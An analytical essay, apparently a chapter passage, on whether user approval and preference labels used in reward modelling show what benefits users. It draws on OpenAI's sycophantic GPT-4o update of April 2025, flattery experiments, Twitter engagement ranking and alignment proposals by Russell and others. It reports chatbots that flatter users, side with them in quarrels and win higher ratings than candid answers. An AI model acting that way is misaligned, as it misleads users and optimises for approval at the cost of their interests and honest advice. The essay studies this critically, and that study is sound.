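A labeller chooses between two answers soon after reading them, and the label does not record what later happened to the person who asked. If developers assume that the chosen answer does the user more good, they reason as Hicks did when he called people "better off" for rising on their own scale of preferences. Neither reward modelling nor the theory of demand requires this assumption, because a reward model can predict which answers people will choose even if those answers are bad for the user.

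### What a label records

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has stopped speaking to his sister because she was late repaying a loan, and asks whether he was right. One answer says he was right to stand up for himself. The other asks whether she knew when he needed the money, and suggests that he ring her. A labeller might like the first answer more because it is kinder. If the company instructs labellers to choose the more balanced answer, the same labeller might pick the second. If the company asks which answer would help the man more, the labeller has to guess, because that depends on what his sister is like and what she says when he rings.

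A label can record what the labeller likes, what the labeller thinks the instructions require, or what the labeller expects to benefit the user. Only the first resembles the ordinalists' standard, each person's own ranking. A labeller who applies instructions may have to pick an answer he dislikes. A labeller who predicts what would help the user is judging someone else's welfare by his own standard, a task Hicks left to prophets and social reformers.

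Even when a label records liking, it usually comes from someone other than the user. Clara pays for the bread she buys and eats it herself, but a paid labeller has no quarrel with the sister and loses nothing if the advice is bad. An economist would therefore treat the label as information about the labeller's preferences, not the man's.

The labeller and the user are the same person when users rate answers to their own questions, for example by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These ratings come closest to the economists' standard, but people usually give them before they have followed the advice. A user can tell at once whether a joke is funny, but can't yet tell whether advice about ringing his sister was good.

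### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, each with its own weight. It believes that the changes in this update together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

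Suppose a candid answer scores 3 on the main reward and 1 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 2 and 4. If feedback has 20 per cent of the weight, the candid answer wins by 2.6 to 2.4. If feedback has 30 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 2.6 to 2.4. A modest change in the weights can reverse which answer training favours, even if people's opinions of both answers stay the same.

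Before the release, OpenAI let a few users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the version because of the users' positive response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

This is good evidence that approval can mislead a company about which model is better by the company's own standards. The ratings came from users themselves, so we can't blame labellers for misjudging what users like. The evidence is weaker about the effect of the thumbs-up data in particular, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and had made several other changes at the same time, including to how the model uses memory of past conversations. OpenAI also did not report measuring whether the users who liked the new version were worse off.

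OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help, because a user knows more about whether advice worked a month after receiving it. But people can be satisfied with bad advice if they never learn what they missed. The man who didn't ring his sister may still be pleased with the flattering answer because he never found out that she wanted to apologise.

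### Flattering advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how flattery affects users as well as what users think of it. They first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average.

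They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people each talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their past. They randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the chatbot. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the study with the same title).

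| After the conversation | Flattered group compared with the other group |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions | 13% higher |

If developers trained a reward model on these ratings, it would probably learn to score flattering answers higher.

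In the other two experiments, people read a post that the forum had condemned and imagined that they had written it. Those who read a flattering reply were again more convinced that they were in the right, by 62 per cent in one experiment and 43 per cent in the other, and rated the reply more highly. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 per cent of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others. Like labellers, these people were reading about someone else's quarrel, so replacing users with labellers may not remove the preference for flattery. But a labeller who does not imagine being the writer might be harder to flatter.

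All three experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, so we can't tell how much of the difference in ratings came from liking flattery and how much from disliking being told they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues found it difficult to create a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

It is also unclear how often the flattery was bad for the users themselves. Nobody established who was at fault in the real quarrels. A woman whose friend had stolen from her might be right not to apologise, and the flattering chatbot would then have given her better advice than the disapproving one. The imagined quarrels are better evidence that flattery misleads people, since the forum had found the writers at fault. But an apology partly benefits the person who receives it. Participants also answered the questions straight after reading a reply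 or talking to the chatbot, so the experiments do not show whether anyone later lost a friend.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Labellers and Cheng's participants gave opinions, whereas economists such as Samuelson preferred to rely on what people do. Social-media companies also rely largely on behaviour. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or stay on it for at least two minutes. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with this ranking than when they saw the newest posts first. If we go by revealed preference, users preferred the algorithm's ranking.

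In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted to see. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten newest posts from accounts that person followed. They mixed the posts together and asked, for each one, whether the person wanted to see posts like it.

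Overall, users rated the algorithm's posts only slightly higher than the newest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary). They rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest political posts. The algorithm's posts also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

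Milli and colleagues' results do not settle whether the time people spend on angry posts shows what they really want, because neither clicks nor survey answers measure how well someone's life is going. An economist who trusts behaviour could say that it does, and that people claim to dislike such posts because it sounds respectable. But someone can find it hard to stop reading a post and still wish they had never seen it.

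Milli and colleagues also used the survey answers to build a feed of the ten posts each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. So following people's stated preferences removed only the attacks they disliked, much as Cheng's participants preferred a chatbot that took their side.

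The new feed could use only about twenty posts per person, and the algorithm had picked about half of them, so a company with more posts to choose from might get a different result. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The effects on readers may not last. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms that found no significant effect on hostility between political groups over up to three months.

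Comparisons between chatbot answers are more like the survey than the clicks, because the labeller stops to judge. If reflection improves people's judgement, labels should be better evidence of benefit than engagement is. But Cheng's participants also stopped to judge, and they still rated flattering answers higher.

### Following users for a month

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment on effects that last longer than a conversation. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

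Outcomes did not differ significantly between the assigned groups. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. If we took heavy use as a sign that a product is good for someone, we would conclude that the chatbot had helped these people most.

This does not show that the chatbot harmed them. Loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot more, and the experiment did not randomly assign how long people talked. OpenAI, which worked on the research with MIT, also says the correlation with heavy use does not establish causation. Participants were less lonely on average at the end than at the beginning, but since everyone used a chatbot, we don't know whether they would have become less lonely without one.

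The type of chatbot may still make a difference even though the groups did not differ significantly, because the groups were too small to detect a small effect reliably. Each of the three ways of using the chatbot had about 327 people. If one of them changed loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation compared with another, a simple comparison between two groups of this size would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 1,600 people in each group.

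One answer among hundreds probably affects a user's life much less than a month with a different kind of chatbot would. Developers who wanted to reward each answer for that effect would therefore have almost no evidence to use, while a labeller can compare two answers in a few minutes. This is a good practical reason to train on approval, but it does not make approval better evidence that users benefit.

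### Whether preferences are the right target

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy people's preferences. The machine should start out uncertain about these preferences and learn about them from what people do. Russell uses "preferences" to mean how people would rank whole future lives if they could watch a film of each one and then choose.

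On this view, a thumbs-up is weak evidence. The man may like being told he was right, but if he could watch both films, he might choose the life in which he rings his sister. Russell also does not assume that behaviour directly reveals what people want. When the Go champion Lee Sedol played a losing move against a computer, it would be absurd to conclude that he wanted to lose.

One reason to prefer Russell's approach is that a machine designed to be uncertain about what we want has an incentive to let us correct it or switch it off. Another is that developers don't have to decide what a good life is, because the machine can help one person live quietly and another seek company. The evidence about flattery is an objection to training on quick ratings, and Russell can accept it while keeping his goal of satisfying people's preferences.

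But nobody can watch the films, so developers would have to work out what people would choose if they could, and would face the same difficulties as philosophers who count only informed preferences. What people prefer may also depend on what the machine has already done. After years of flattery, the man may sincerely prefer a life without his sister. Russell recognises this danger, and argues that social-media algorithms can increase clicks by making users' preferences more predictable. To prevent this, we have to decide which changes to people's preferences are acceptable, which is the same problem as with the woman who came to prefer keeping house.

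Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target altogether. They object that preferences leave out much of what people mean when they call something kind or fair, that utility numbers cannot represent values that may have no common scale, and that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. We already judge doctors partly by whether they follow good practice, even if some patients leave unhappy. If a user describes a quarrel with a sister, a similar standard could require a chatbot to ask about the sister's side before deciding who was right.

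Russell could reply that people want doctors and chatbots to follow such standards, so his target already includes them. The two views differ on a well-informed person who still wants something the role forbids. Suppose a user understands the experiments on flattery but still wants a chatbot that always takes his side. On Russell's view, this preference counts in favour of flattering him, although his sister's preferences count too. On Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view, whether the chatbot should flatter him depends on whether a good assistant would.

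Their proposal needs people to agree on the standards, and patients, doctors and insurers may want different ones. If they vote or bargain, they have to combine conflicting preferences again, this time about standards instead of answers. Standards may still be easier to agree on than individual answers, because people who disagree about the man and his sister could accept a rule that chatbots should not deceive users.

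*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI systems "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about that should separate lasting values from passing preferences. A model of the man's values might include that he wants to be a good brother, and a developer could then judge answers by whether they help him to be one. A label that records only which answer he liked does not contain this information.

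It can be hard, however, to tell which of a person's preferences is the lasting one. Ben's resolutions to save and his spending on payday have both lasted for years. Edelman and colleagues want to avoid imposing one vision of a good life, so they presumably have to let Ben correct the description of his values. But then the model depends on his approval of the description, and he may approve of a flattering one.

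### Developers' stated aims and paternalism

OpenAI says it places "significant weight on aligning model values with people's welfare". Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery when the company released the April 2025 update. Anthropic, in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, asks them to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It accepts that users may rely on Claude, as long as they would endorse this on reflection.

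These companies therefore do not claim that whatever users approve of is good for them. After the April update, OpenAI wrote that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly, which treats approval as fallible evidence of benefit. This counts against the idea that developers adopted the economists' step from "preferred" to "better off" without saying so. But the rule against flattery did not stop the update, because OpenAI was not testing for flattery and let users' approval decide the matter. A company that mainly measures approval can therefore act on an assumption that its principles reject.

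Some people will object that it is paternalistic for developers to decide what is good for users. OpenAI said in 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the company trains the model to give answers it thinks are good for users instead of answers they like, a few employees influence how so many strangers live. The company's interests may also affect its judgement, because flattered users are more likely to come back and it could easily persuade itself that a little flattery is good for them.

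This objection is strong when a model withholds something that a person wants. A climber who asks about conditions on a dangerous route and gets a lecture about risk is denied useful information, and she is probably a better judge than the developer of whether the climb is worth it. The objection is much weaker when a model is honest about something the user would rather not hear. If the chatbot points out that the sister may not have known when the loan was due, the man can still decide not to ring her, and he has more information than a flattering answer would have given him. Developers can therefore discourage flattery out of respect for people's right to decide for themselves, without claiming to know what is good for them. This reasoning does not support a chatbot that condemns users whatever they have done, like the disapproving one in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

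Developers can also give users more control. OpenAI promised to let people choose between several default personalities and give feedback that changes the model's behaviour during a conversation. This works well for tone, since people can easily tell whether they like it. But many users will never change the settings, and OpenAI admits that no single default can suit everyone. Developers who train the default on thumbs-up ratings still have to judge what is good for users, because they must decide whether to count a user's opinion right after reading an answer or a month later.
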